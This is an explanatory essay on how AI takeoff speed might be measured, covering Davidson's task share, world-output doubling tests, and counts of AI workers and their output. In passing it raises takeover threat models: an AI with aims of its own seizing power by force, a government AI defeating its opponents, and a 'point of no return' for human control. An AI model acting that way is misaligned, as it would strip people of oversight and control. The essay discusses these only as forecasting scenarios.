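# Measuring the collective capability of all AI systems across all cognitive tasks

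## What the quantity is and why takeoff forecasts call for it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from significantly capable to far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Writers define its start and end differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI. According to the research group AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) starts takeoff earlier, at AI that is still weaker than people overall but could already add trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. Davidson thinks the bigger disagreements are about this earlier stretch, which he ends at AGI (artificial general intelligence),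 defined as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can.

Takeoff speed matters because it determines how long people have to react. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists several consequences of a fast takeoff. There is less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point when it is too late to act. Safety researchers have less time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Progress also has less time to spread around the world, so a single company or state is more likely to gain a decisive lead. However, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff also means that AGI arrives later, because weaker systems have done less to speed up the research.

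But a speed is a rate of change in something, and it is not obvious what that something should be.

### Capability and impact

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI could do, from impact takeoff, the rise in AI's actual effect on the world. Impact takeoff starts when that effect is significant, which in economic terms he suggests is about $5 trillion a year of added output, and ends with a transformation on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

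Either the capabilities takeoff or the impact takeoff can be the faster one. If AI improves quickly but regulation and safety concerns keep it out of the economy for decades, the capabilities takeoff is fast and the impact takeoff is slow. If delays to adoption shrink as the systems get better, impact rises faster than capability did. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes the extreme case, in which regulation blocks nearly all economic use until an AI with aims of its own takes power by force, and the whole impact comes at once.

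In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson roughly estimates the gap. He guesses that it will take about three years to go from AI that could take over 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could take over all of them. He guesses that the world will take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, assuming the AI is aligned (does what people want). He expects adoption to be slower because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organisations that stand to lose will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions. He holds this view weakly, since a laboratory might, for instance, keep its best systems for its own research and release them only once they are superhuman, making the impact sudden.

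The distinction also resolves some apparent disagreements. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) split the process into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations build it into their products and work, and society measurably changes. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

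### The quantity that nobody can measure

To discuss capability in general, Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. In his example of a plumber, turning the wrench is physical, but taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do next are all cognitive, even though the plumber has to be in the room. The term therefore covers nearly all knowledge work and much manual work.

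Researchers mostly measure AI capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that existing metrics typically capture the performance of specific systems at narrow tasks, such as the error rate on one benchmark or a cluster of them. For takeoff, Davidson wanted a quantity describing "the collective capabilities of all AI systems across all cognitive tasks", but he knew of no straightforwardly measurable way to quantify this. He instead took his quantities from a growth model, a set of equations of the kind economists use to work out how output changes as labour, capital and technology change. He thought these quantities would have meaningful analogues in the real world, but said they were mostly not straightforwardly measurable, "at least not today". He called them metrics of takeoff only in the sense that they quantify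 its speed.

A benchmark score differs from the quantity Davidson wanted in two ways. It covers one system rather than all systems, and the tasks on the test rather than all cognitive tasks. In either case, the narrower measure can rise without the broader one rising, and vice versa. Suppose an economy has ten equally important cognitive tasks and two AI systems. System A can do tasks 1 to 4, and system B can do tasks 3 to 6. The only benchmark covers tasks 1 to 5. In one possible event, A's developer releases a better version that can do tasks 1 to 6. In another, A stays the same and a small firm releases system C, which can do only tasks 9 and 10.

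| | Best single system, benchmark tasks | All systems, benchmark tasks | Best single system, all tasks | All systems, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Better version of A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| New system C instead | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The better version of A raises the benchmark record from 80% to 100%, but AI as a whole can do nothing new, because B could already do tasks 5 and 6. System C adds a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to what AI can do, without changing the record. Pooling every system's benchmark results would also miss this gain, because the benchmark doesn't include tasks 9 and 10.

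Davidson's quantity corresponds to the last column, and the real thing is a good deal harder than the toy. Tasks differ in importance. Systems do them more or less well. A and B together might manage task 7, which neither can do alone, and there may not be enough computers to run C for everyone who wants it. It would also be a mistake to drop the word "collective" and simply follow the best system. Davidson's framework fits most naturally with an AGI made of many systems, none of them as general as a person, so that in principle the last column could reach ten out of ten while the column beside it stayed well short. (His own expectation is that a single system able to do nearly everything would follow soon after.)

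### World output as a substitute

Statisticians do measure one very broad quantity, economic output. World output is the total of all countries' gross domestic product (GDP). If AI transforms the world, the effect should eventually appear in the growth of world output.

The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and similarly an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. At today's rate of about 3%, a doubling takes roughly 24 years. Christiano expects takeoff to be slow in this sense. He argues that it is easier to figure out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will build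 a slightly worse AGI first, and that AI would already produce growth almost as fast as AGI would.

The *Takeoff speeds report* generalises the definition by using the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast takeoff and a ratio of 2 or less slow. He calculated past ratios from David Roodman's long-run estimates of world output. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since 1913 all had ratios below 2. A ratio of 4 would be higher than any in his table, which covers about seven thousand years, although he notes that one may have occurred around the agricultural revolution, where the table begins. His best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a chance of more than 20% that some ratio would exceed 8.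 He also uses a cruder measure, the number of years annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, which is easier to picture but has arbitrary endpoints.

So there is a measurable definition of takeoff speed, with a historical record to compare it against. Why look for anything else?

One reason, given by Kokotajlo (2020) in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, is that faster growth is an effect of better AI and so has to come after it. He wants to forecast the "point of no return", the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That is also an effect of AI capabilities, but quite possibly of different ones and with a different delay. Winning a political struggle may take less time than building the factories that speed up a whole economy. It may also need only one very clever AI, even if that AI costs a million dollars a day, whereas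 automating millions of jobs needs AI that is cheaper than people.

Kokotajlo gives two scenarios in which the output definition misclassifies a takeoff. In the first, which Christiano's test would classify as fast, AI improves gradually and everybody can see it coming, but products take years to spread. By the time they do, research has sped up so much that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In the second, which the test would classify as slow, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon defeats its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy much, and output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

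Kokotajlo offers these stories only to show that the link between output and what he cares about is loose. Such delays have precedents. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They add that software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Kokotajlo reports in a later note that Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies.

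Kokotajlo's objection applies to a measure of what AI can do across all cognitive tasks as well as to output. If a few particular skills decide when the point of no return comes, that measure would not give the date either. Davidson concedes that his own framework cannot predict when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion or deception.

Another problem, raised in a post on the forum LessWrong, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, is that AI could grow steadily for years as a small part of the economy and show up in total output only at the end. One reply to the post gives an example in which takeoff still counts as slow. Suppose total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total then happens as AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of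 human output, which together with ordinary human growth more than doubled the total. This result depends on the tripling, though. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans, and total output would have come nowhere near doubling in the previous four years. AI output grows smoothly in both cases, so the definition separates them by how fast AI output multiplies, and anyone watching total output would learn this late.

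The last problem would remain even if there were no delays. Some inputs are physical, and no amount of thinking can replace the bricks in a house. In the growth model of the *Takeoff speeds report*, if capital and technology stay fixed while cognitive labour goes to infinity, output rises only about fourfold, however long one waits. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two, so a tenfold increase in collective capability would look like a period of fairly good economic growth. The fourfold figure is uncertain. Davidson's published summary gives about sixfold for much the same case, and he calls his numbers there a wild guess. But he also guesses there that unlimited AGIs would speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold. If that is even roughly right, the effect on output is a very poor guide to the effect on chips or weapons.

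Output is still worth tracking. It is concrete, and people already collect data on it. It goes along with military power, technological progress and the productive capacity of civilisation, which are much of the reason for caring about AI. Attribution is less of a problem than it might seem, because Davidson expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or a comparable breakthrough, so a sharp acceleration with no other obvious cause would point to AI. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff. He trusts his capability forecasts more, though, because forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus others about equipment, regulation and the labour of fitting AI into existing work, and these may differ between fields.

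However, the capability metrics are harder to track, and Davidson acknowledges in the *Takeoff speeds report* that there is some risk they are "made-up concepts" that come out of a growth model and have no grounding in reality. He still puts them first and reports output alongside them. Most of them start from the percentage of the world's cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform.

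## The share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform

Economists who study automation often treat production as a set of tasks. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) reviews models in which every industry has to complete a range of tasks, and each task goes either to workers with a given type of skill or to capital, such as machines and software. Davidson divides the economy in the same way. His basic measure of AI capability is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform (the "task share").

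To get a percentage, he has to decide how much each task counts. Proofreading a leaflet and planning a hospital shouldn't count equally just because each is one task. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he weights them by money:

weight of a task = dollars people earned while doing it in 2020 ÷ dollars people earned in total in 2020

A person's earnings from a task are the hours they spend on it times their hourly pay. Davidson puts the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year, so a group of tasks that people earn $500 billion a year from has a weight of 1%. The task share is the sum of the weights of the tasks that AI can readily perform.

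Weighting tasks by earnings uses pay as a proxy for importance. A more exact definition of a task's weight is the percentage by which output would rise if people did 1% more of it. The two definitions agree if employers use labour efficiently, because an employer who gets more from an extra dollar spent on one task than on another will move staff to the first task until the difference disappears. They disagree where pay is a poor guide to a task's usefulness, as it may be for nursing in a town where only one hospital employs nurses.

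The formula divides by all earnings, including pay for physical work. If half of all pay were for physical effort, an AI that could do every cognitive task would score only 50%. The share can reach 100% only if the formula either divides by pay for cognitive work alone or treats all pay as pay for cognitive work. Davidson's growth model takes the second approach, since it contains no tasks that need physical labour, and he concedes that this makes his dollar figures somewhat high. Pay for the two kinds of work is also hard to separate, because a worker can do both at once. A plumber, for example, charges a single price for deciding how to turn the wrench and turning it.

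Davidson uses the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of AI capability as a tide rising over a landscape of tasks. If each task's area is proportional to what people earned from doing it in 2020, the task share is the fraction of the land under water.

### What "readily" adds

AI can readily perform a task, in Davidson's sense, if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging the work so that AI performs the task in practice. They must also be able to make these changes within a year if they prioritised them.

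Suppose a hospital is considering using AI to write the letters patients take home, but its records sit in three computer systems that don't exchange data. If staff could connect the systems in six months and the savings would cover the cost, AI can readily write the letters, even if no hospital has started using it for this. AI can't readily write them if connecting the systems would take two years of rebuilding, however good the demonstration looked, or if the work would take six months but the hospital would never recover the cost.

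The profit condition excludes tasks where AI needs so much preparation and correction that people might as well do the work themselves. The one-year limit excludes tasks that AI could do only after a long reorganisation of everything around it. This limit is a convention, and a two-year limit would give a higher share for the same AI.

Davidson deliberately leaves out the price at which AI performs the task. At the prices he used, a chip that does about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second rents for $1 an hour. A standard mid-range estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, so ten such chips could provide that much computation for about $10 an hour. Computing gets cheaper every year, so he expects that once AI can perform a task, it will soon do so for less than a person would charge.

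Davidson cautions that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up once AI is adding trillions of dollars to the economy, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run. In that second case, he thinks it is more meaningful to track when automating the task becomes profitable. There is also some doubt about the $10 figure, because elsewhere in the report he gives average world income as about $10,000 a year, which is $5 an hour for 2,000 hours of work. At the prices he started from, a brain-sized AI would therefore cost more than the average worker, so his argument depends on prices continuing to fall or on most tasks needing much less than a whole brain's worth of computing.

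The word "profitable" also reintroduces cost, because whether an adjustment is profitable depends on what the AI costs to run afterwards. Under a strict reading of the profit condition, Kokotajlo's imagined government AI, which thinks as well as a person for $10,000 an hour, could readily perform almost no tasks, so its task share would be close to zero even in the year it won the war. Counting only the cost of the adjustments avoids this, but then the share includes tasks that no business would hand over to the AI.

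### Weights from 2020 and weights from today

Suppose an economy has three cognitive tasks, and in 2020 people earn $50 from task A, $30 from B and $20 from C. AI then learns to do A and nothing else. Firms start using AI instead of people for A, and payments for the three tasks change. For simplicity, total payments stay at $100 in this example.

| Task | Earnings in 2020 | Payments after firms automate A |
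|---|---|---|
| A (AI can do it) | $50 | $5 |
| B | $30 | $55 |
| C | $20 | $40 |
| Share AI can do | 50% | 5% |

With 2020 weights AI can do half of all cognitive tasks. With current weights the same AI can do a twentieth of them.

Payments for A collapse because A has become plentiful. More of A is worth little without more of B and C, so buyers spend their money on the tasks that are still scarce. Davidson's historical example is food. Producing it once took up a large part of what people did, but it became a small part of the economy as machines took over, while healthcare and education, which are harder to automate, became larger parts of it. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The remaining $5 goes to whoever owns the AI. If current weights counted only what people earn, as the 2020 formula does, task A would have no weight once AI had replaced everybody, and the measure would include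 only abilities that nobody was using.

Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation. With 2020 as the base year, a Laspeyres index uses base-year weights and compares what the goods people bought in 2020 cost then and now. A Paasche index uses current-year weights and makes the same comparison for the goods people buy now. The two usually give different rates because people buy more of what has become cheap. This is called the index-number problem. Neither rate is the true one, and the usual advice is to choose the weights to suit the question.

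In the example, 50% is the share of the work people earned money from in 2020 that AI could do. This share doesn't change just because the economy pays for different work, so it can be used to compare AI's ability at two dates. Davidson fixes the weights for this reason, and he picked 2020 for convenience. The 5% is the share of what the economy now pays for that AI can do, which is useful to someone who wants to raise output next year. By Davidson's more exact definition, doing 1% more of A would now add 0.05% to output, and doing 1% more of B would add 0.55%. But the current-weight share is a perverse measure of capability. After AI learned A and before any firm used it, people were still earning $50 from A, so this share was also 50%. It fell to 5% because firms put the AI to work.

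Fixed weights go out of date, however. In his appendix, Davidson answers the objection that machines have already automated more than 70% of the tasks people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. He replies that the effect on growth depends on how fast automation happens. In the models he uses, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output per person by at least ten, because everyone can move to the remaining 10% of tasks while machines increase the output of the others to match. Over 300 years, this might mean growth of about 1% a year, but over ten years it would mean more than 20% a year. He adds that AI might eventually automate everything, which past technology never did, and that growth models tend to treat this case differently.

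The objection also shows that the task share depends heavily on the base year. With weights from 1700, the share had passed 70% before anyone built a chatbot. Weights from 2020 count little of that progress, because few people still earned money from the tasks that machines had taken over. So the task share measures progress only on the work that machines had left to people by 2020.

### Dividing work into tasks

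A task such as giving medical advice has many subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own. Davidson therefore says that "task" should mean the lowest-level subtask, so that nobody has to decide how to count a task that AI can partly perform.

The share of work that AI can do depends heavily on how finely the work is divided into tasks. If a bookkeeper earns $100 and keeping the books counts as one task, which AI can't fully do, the share is 0%. If the job is instead divided into entering figures ($40), matching payments to invoices ($30), judging doubtful items ($20) and answering the owner's questions ($10), and AI can do only the first two, the share is 70%. Dividing the judging of doubtful items into looking up the rule ($15), which AI can do, and applying it ($5), which it can't, raises the share to 85%. As long as an AI that can do a whole task can also do its parts, a finer division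 can only raise the share or leave it unchanged. There is no obvious point at which to stop dividing, since even adding two numbers, which a pocket calculator can do, is a subtask of bookkeeping.

In practice, the word "readily" has to limit how finely tasks are divided. If a piece is so small that handing it to AI takes more effort than it saves, AI can't readily perform it. But the right division then depends on how easy it is to pass work back and forth, which changes as the tools improve.

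Some jobs also have parts that are worth little when done separately. Suppose a lawyer spends 60 minutes reading a contract and 20 minutes advising the client, and is paid at the same rate for both. AI can read contracts and list the worrying clauses, so measured by earnings it can do 75% of the job. But the lawyer has to know the contract to answer the client's questions, so she still spends 50 minutes reading it. The AI saves her 10 of the 80 minutes, or 12.5%. One could also describe her task as reading in order to advise, which the AI didn't do for her at all. The share would then be 0% instead of 75%, even though the AI is the same.

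If much of the world's work is like this, the task share could stay low until AI can take over whole jobs, and then rise very quickly. Davidson lists practical barriers to partial automation as one reason AI that can do 100% of tasks might need only a little more training than AI that can do 20%.

Automating one task can also make neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Once a firm has automated one step, the work around it usually becomes more standardised, so a weaker AI may be able to do the next step. Davidson agrees with this objection. In his model, whether AI can perform a task depends only on how advanced the AI is, and he sees no simple fix. He suggests that a better model would lower the training needed for AI to perform 30% of tasks if a few years had passed since it became able to perform 20%. He thinks this would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs somewhat less likely,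 but he leaves it out because his other uncertainties about training are much larger.

### Work that earned little or nothing in 2020

The MIT Work of the Future Task Force (2020) found that more than 60% of the jobs people did in 2018 did not yet exist in 1940. If jobs change as much over the next few decades, much of what people do in 2050 will have no weight in the formula. AI might be able to perform 100% of the cognitive tasks of 2020 while people still earn a living from other tasks that it can't do.

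Davidson says this objection has some force. He offers what he calls a dodge, which is to treat each new task as a new use for an old one that AI can't yet perform. The old task then becomes more important, which his growth model already predicts for tasks that AI hasn't taken over. He would also count an AI as able to do everything only if it could do the new tasks too. The dodge may save the growth model, but it does little to fix the measure. If the new tasks count towards 100%, the capability AI needs to reach it changes as people find new things to do. Davidson says the objection makes him regard the percentage as less useful and meaningful.

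Economists also deal with new goods in an index by updating the weights every year and linking the yearly changes together. In the three-task example, AI first takes over A, which was half of what people earned. A new task D then appears, and people earn $55 from B, $40 from C and $95 from D. When AI learns B, which is 29% of these earnings, people are left with 71% of the remaining half, or about 36%. The linked share is therefore 64%, whereas the share with 2020 weights is 80%. The linked figure accounts for D, but it is no longer a percentage of any particular set of tasks, and it can depend on the order in which AI learned the tasks.

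AI will create some of the new tasks itself. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in a study of AI and skills, mentions people setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them, fitting their decisions into other work and preparing their training material. It also describes how paid work can become unpaid. When restaurant customers order on their phones, they do the work of taking the order without being paid for it. This is easy to mistake for automation in the statistics.

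Unpaid thinking has no weight, so being able to do it doesn't raise an AI's task share. Examples include planning a family's week, helping a child with fractions, studying for an exam and deciding how to vote. Pay also varies between countries, so an hour of mathematics teaching in a rich country can count for many times as much as the same hour in a poor one.

A more serious difficulty for takeoff is that some work earns a tiny share of the world's pay but has large consequences. At one point Davidson assumes that about 20,000 highly skilled people work on improving AI software. If each earned $500,000 a year, together they would earn $10 billion, or 0.02% of the world's pay. An AI able to do all of their work and nothing else would therefore have a task share of 0.02%, even though it could start the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Someone tracking only the world-economy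 share would get almost no warning of this. Davidson deals with the problem by defining a second share for research and development, in which a task's weight depends on how much it adds to research output.

AI can also do some tasks that no person can. The OECD chapter describes how financial firms went from one person looking after a handful of clients to systems that handle enormous numbers of them, predict what each will do and suggest what to sell them. Davidson treats such new ways of working as AI doing more of a task it had already taken over. That seems fair for client portfolios, since a person could look after any one of them. It works less well for tasks that no person could do and nobody was paid for in 2020, such as noticing a pattern that shows up only when one mind reads ten million case files together.

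### Past 100%

AI can keep improving after it can perform nearly all cognitive tasks, but the share of tasks it can perform will barely change. Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and his best guess is that it would follow less than a year after AI that matches a human professional at nearly all of them. The task share would be about 100% at both dates, so he needs other quantities to measure progress between them, such as the number of AI workers and their combined output.

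The task share also stops registering improvement on each task once AI can do it, long before the total nears 100%. According to the OECD chapter, chess programs became superhuman in the late 1990s. They have kept improving since. In a comparison that the *Takeoff speeds report* reproduces, a 2021 program is about 1,000 rating points stronger than a 1998 program when both search the same number of positions. At that gap, the weaker side almost never scores. If chess counted as a task that AI could do by 1998, the task share would reflect none of this improvement. Whether AI is slightly or vastly better than the person it replaces may not matter much for most office work, but for persuasion, weapons design or planning a military campaign, it could matter more than the next ten percentage points of ordinary tasks.

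A smaller problem is that, at low values, a rise in the share may reflect progress in one big occupation rather than a broad gain in ability. Davidson measures takeoff from a share of 20%, a choice he admits is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too low because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and 50% would be too high because the world might already be changing drastically by then.

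### Looking for a list of all cognitive tasks

Davidson responds to the objection that nobody could measure the task share by saying that economists have tried to measure this kind of thing. In principle, he says, one could list the concrete tasks each person performs, use their hours and salary to estimate what they earn for each task, and judge whether AI could do that task with a limited amount of engineering and rearrangement. This involves many arbitrary judgement calls, but he thinks it could still support rough conclusions.

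No complete list of cognitive tasks exists. The closest are the databases that governments keep to describe jobs. The OECD chapter covers three of them. The American O*NET has more than 1,000 occupational titles, the international ISCO has more than 1,500 categories of occupation, and the European ESCO covers about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills. ISCO's categories are kinds of job and ESCO's skills are things a worker knows how to do, so neither is a record of what workers spend their days doing.

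O*NET comes closer, because it breaks occupations into task statements. An unofficial copy of one entry, Singulariki's *Consider airport altitudes, outside temperatures, plane weights, and wind speeds and directions*, describes how commercial pilots work out the speed they need for take-off. It is one of 26 rated tasks for the occupation, and nearly all pilots say it is relevant to their job. The ratings cover importance and relevance, but Davidson's formula needs hours and pay. Dividing a pilot's salary equally among the 26 tasks would assign a little under 4% to each, even though the take-off calculation takes minutes and watching the instruments takes most of the flight. Weighting by importance wouldn't solve this, because a calculation can be vital to safety and still take very little of a pilot's paid time.

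Time-use surveys would supply some of the missing hours. They ask a sample of people what they did the day before, and they include unpaid activities, which the occupational databases leave out. But the American Time Use Survey, for example, records time at a job mostly as work, with no breakdown of what the person was doing. The databases list tasks without hours, and the surveys would add hours for hardly any of those tasks. Neither source would contain the plumber's second-by-second decisions.

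The OECD chapter argues that judging AI by tasks is a mistake. It calls the approach short-sighted, unlikely to be comprehensive and prone to overfitting, meaning that developers can build systems that do well on the listed tasks and on little else. Success at one task is also a poor guide to success at others. Computers beat the best people at Go 20 years after they did so at chess, and the two programs worked in completely different ways. Robots had cleaned floors in homes for years when the chapter appeared, but none could properly clean a table full of objects.

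The authors would prefer to test for abilities, and they list 14, including planning, navigation, understanding language and modelling what others think. They count two abilities as separate if some person, animal or machine could conceivably have one without the other. This rule is meant to avoid a problem with lists made for people, which may group two skills because people who have one tend to have the other, even though an AI might have only one.

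This argument counts against Davidson's measure because nobody can check every task separately. Any real estimate has to infer how AI would do on untested tasks from how it does on tested ones, so the OECD's warning applies. The OECD's alternative also has a gap, because its 14 abilities have no prices attached. To convert them into a percentage of the economy, one would need to know which abilities each job requires and how much of each, and that would again require a list of tasks.

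As a fallback, Davidson says that even if the percentage didn't correspond to reality well at all, it would still be the best way he knows to model AI improving continuously from its present state to full capability. He says a sceptic can treat it as an arbitrary scale between the two. This is a reasonable defence of the growth model. But his starting point of 20% is meant to correspond to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and on an arbitrary scale it wouldn't correspond to anything in particular.

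### Conditions that nobody has tried

Even a perfect list of tasks, with hours and pay for each, would not show which ones AI can readily perform. The definition concerns what would happen if organisations made the change a priority and had a year to carry it out, but for most tasks no organisation has done so.

A firm's failure to use AI for a task doesn't show that the AI can't do it. The AI may have come out only three months ago, the law may forbid its use, or staff may object. Managers may never have thought of using it, or may be waiting for a competitor to go first. An OECD paper distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do, and suggests that most of a doctor's work might one day be possible to automate but stay with doctors for ethical or social reasons.

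Use can also overstate what AI can do, because AI is sometimes used for tasks that it can't readily perform. The same paper points out that when a machine appears to have taken over a whole task, people are often doing new subtasks to keep it running, and that this work is easier to hide when it is mental. A firm may also be running its AI at a loss in the hope that it will get better.

Davidson nevertheless relied on how much AI was being used to estimate what share of cognitive tasks it could perform in 2023. Valuations of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and automating 1% of cognitive tasks would have been worth about $500 billion a year, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1%. He acknowledged that AI's effect on output might be larger than its market. But the size of the market reflects what customers were already buying, while his claim is about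 what AI could have done after a year of determined effort. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had been out for little more than three months when he published. The market figures therefore couldn't establish that the share was below 1%, though he may well have been right.

How much firms use AI is some evidence of what it can do. If AI could save firms hundreds of billions of dollars after a few months of work, some of them would probably start using it. The longer an AI has been available without anyone using it for a task, the harder it is to believe that they easily could. This evidence is strongest when an AI stays the same for several years. If a much better model appears every few months, firms are always in the early stages of adopting one, and use may stay far below ability indefinitely.

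Researchers could also try to create these conditions deliberately, without a complete list of tasks. They could pick workers at random, in proportion to what their occupations earned in 2020, watch what each does in a randomly chosen hour, and pay an organisation to spend a year trying to hand that piece of work to AI at a profit. A thousand trials would give the task share to within about three percentage points, leaving aside disagreements over what counts as success. The trials would be very expensive, and their results would describe an AI that was at least a year old. Testing one task at a time would also miss cases where success depends on automating a neighbouring task. Finally, a task could pass its trial even if the world had only enough computing power to run one copy of the AI, in which case nearly everyone who did that task in 2020 would have to keep doing it.

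## The number of AI workers and their total output

An AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks, but can run only as a single copy, has a task share of 50% yet replaces almost no workers. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* therefore adds three quantities that depend on how much AI the world can run: the full-automation share, the number of human-level AIs that could run at once, and cognitive output.

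### Enough AI to replace everyone

The full-automation share is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform and for which there is enough runtime compute (computing power for running trained AI systems) to replace all the human workers who do them. It uses the same 2020 weights. Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed is the time this share takes to rise from 20% to 100%.

In Davidson's example, people write a billion emails a day, and AI can replace them only if it can write more than a billion equally useful ones. Enough AI to write 900 million would leave the share unchanged, even though it would save people most of the time they spend on email. In his growth model, once AI output is a little above the old human output, it becomes profitable for everybody to stop writing emails and do other work. His reported figures use that point, so they depend on the model, as he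 acknowledges.

The amount of AI needed can also change. People who stop writing emails may spend the time coding, and AI then has to match more human coding to replace them. Different tasks also compete for the same computers. Suppose AI can do both clerical work, which has a weight of 30%, and engineering, which has a weight of 20%. Replacing all the clerks would take 600 AI workers and replacing all the engineers would take 200, but there is only enough compute for 700. AI could fully replace either group but not both, so the full-automation share is at most 30%, while the task share is 50%.

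Some output can be counted, such as emails, and AI companies know how much text their models produce. But most tasks have no natural unit of output, so there is no human total to compare with AI's, and no one has measured the share of tasks on which AI produces more than humans.

Davidson counts human-level AIs more simply, by dividing the world's available computing speed by the speed needed to run one AGI. He likes "10 billion AGIs" as an endpoint for takeoff, because by then the collective cognitive abilities of AIs would significantly exceed those of people. AIs could think faster than people, would spend less time sleeping or in education, and could use smaller models for easier tasks.

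In his model, the world can usually run 10 billion AGIs within two years of training the first one. This is partly because AI speeds up progress in hardware and software, and partly because training AGI takes so many computers. For example, if training takes 10^31 operations over 100 days, the same computers can do about 10^24 operations a second. If each AGI needs 10^15 operations a second to run, that is enough for a billion AGIs. If AGI took much less computation to train, there could be a period when AI could do every task but there weren't enough copies to replace people. Nobody can measure how much computation an AGI needs to run until one exists.

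### Output in units of human workers

Davidson uses "cognitive output" to mean progress per unit of time on software research and in other cognitive fields such as mathematics, strategy and persuasion. He measures it as the number of remote human workers needed to add the same value. For example, if people and AIs together make as much progress on some software in a month as 1,000 people would have made without AI, their cognitive output is 1,000 remote-worker equivalents.

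Davidson counts people and AIs together because their contributions are hard to separate. In his example, output is the number of people multiplied by the number of AIs, so ten of each produce 100 units. Removing either group would reduce output by 100, so crediting each with what it adds would give 200 units, twice the actual total. To isolate AI's effect, he compares actual output with what people would produce without any AI developed after 2020. One of his measures of takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from doubling output to multiplying it by ten.

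Cognitive output comes closest to what Davidson originally wanted, since it reflects both what AIs can do and how many of them there are. But doubling output could mean doubling the speed of progress or doubling the number of equivalent workers. If research teams get in each other's way, it might take four times as many people to make progress twice as fast. An AI that doubled the speed of progress would then have quadrupled output in worker equivalents. Some projects also can't go faster however many people join, so there may be no sensible number of equivalent workers.

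No one can directly observe how much progress would have been made without AI, and outsiders often can't see the actual progress either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaia, this was a subjective estimate for one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

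### Dividing the chips by the workers

The number of AI workers that the world could run is easier to estimate, because at least the numerator, computing power, is physical. Davidson's 2023 figure was ten rented chips to match one brain's 10^15 operations a second, but chips have improved since then. The research institute Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's theoretical speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at low precision, or about two brains. Chips that run AI models achieve much less in practice. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% of the theoretical speed in its estimates for OpenAI, which makes an H100 equivalent to between a tenth and three-fifths of a brain.

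According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating. Much of this compute trains models or supports research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to run models for users. If the whole world did the same, about 8 million H100-equivalents would be running trained models.

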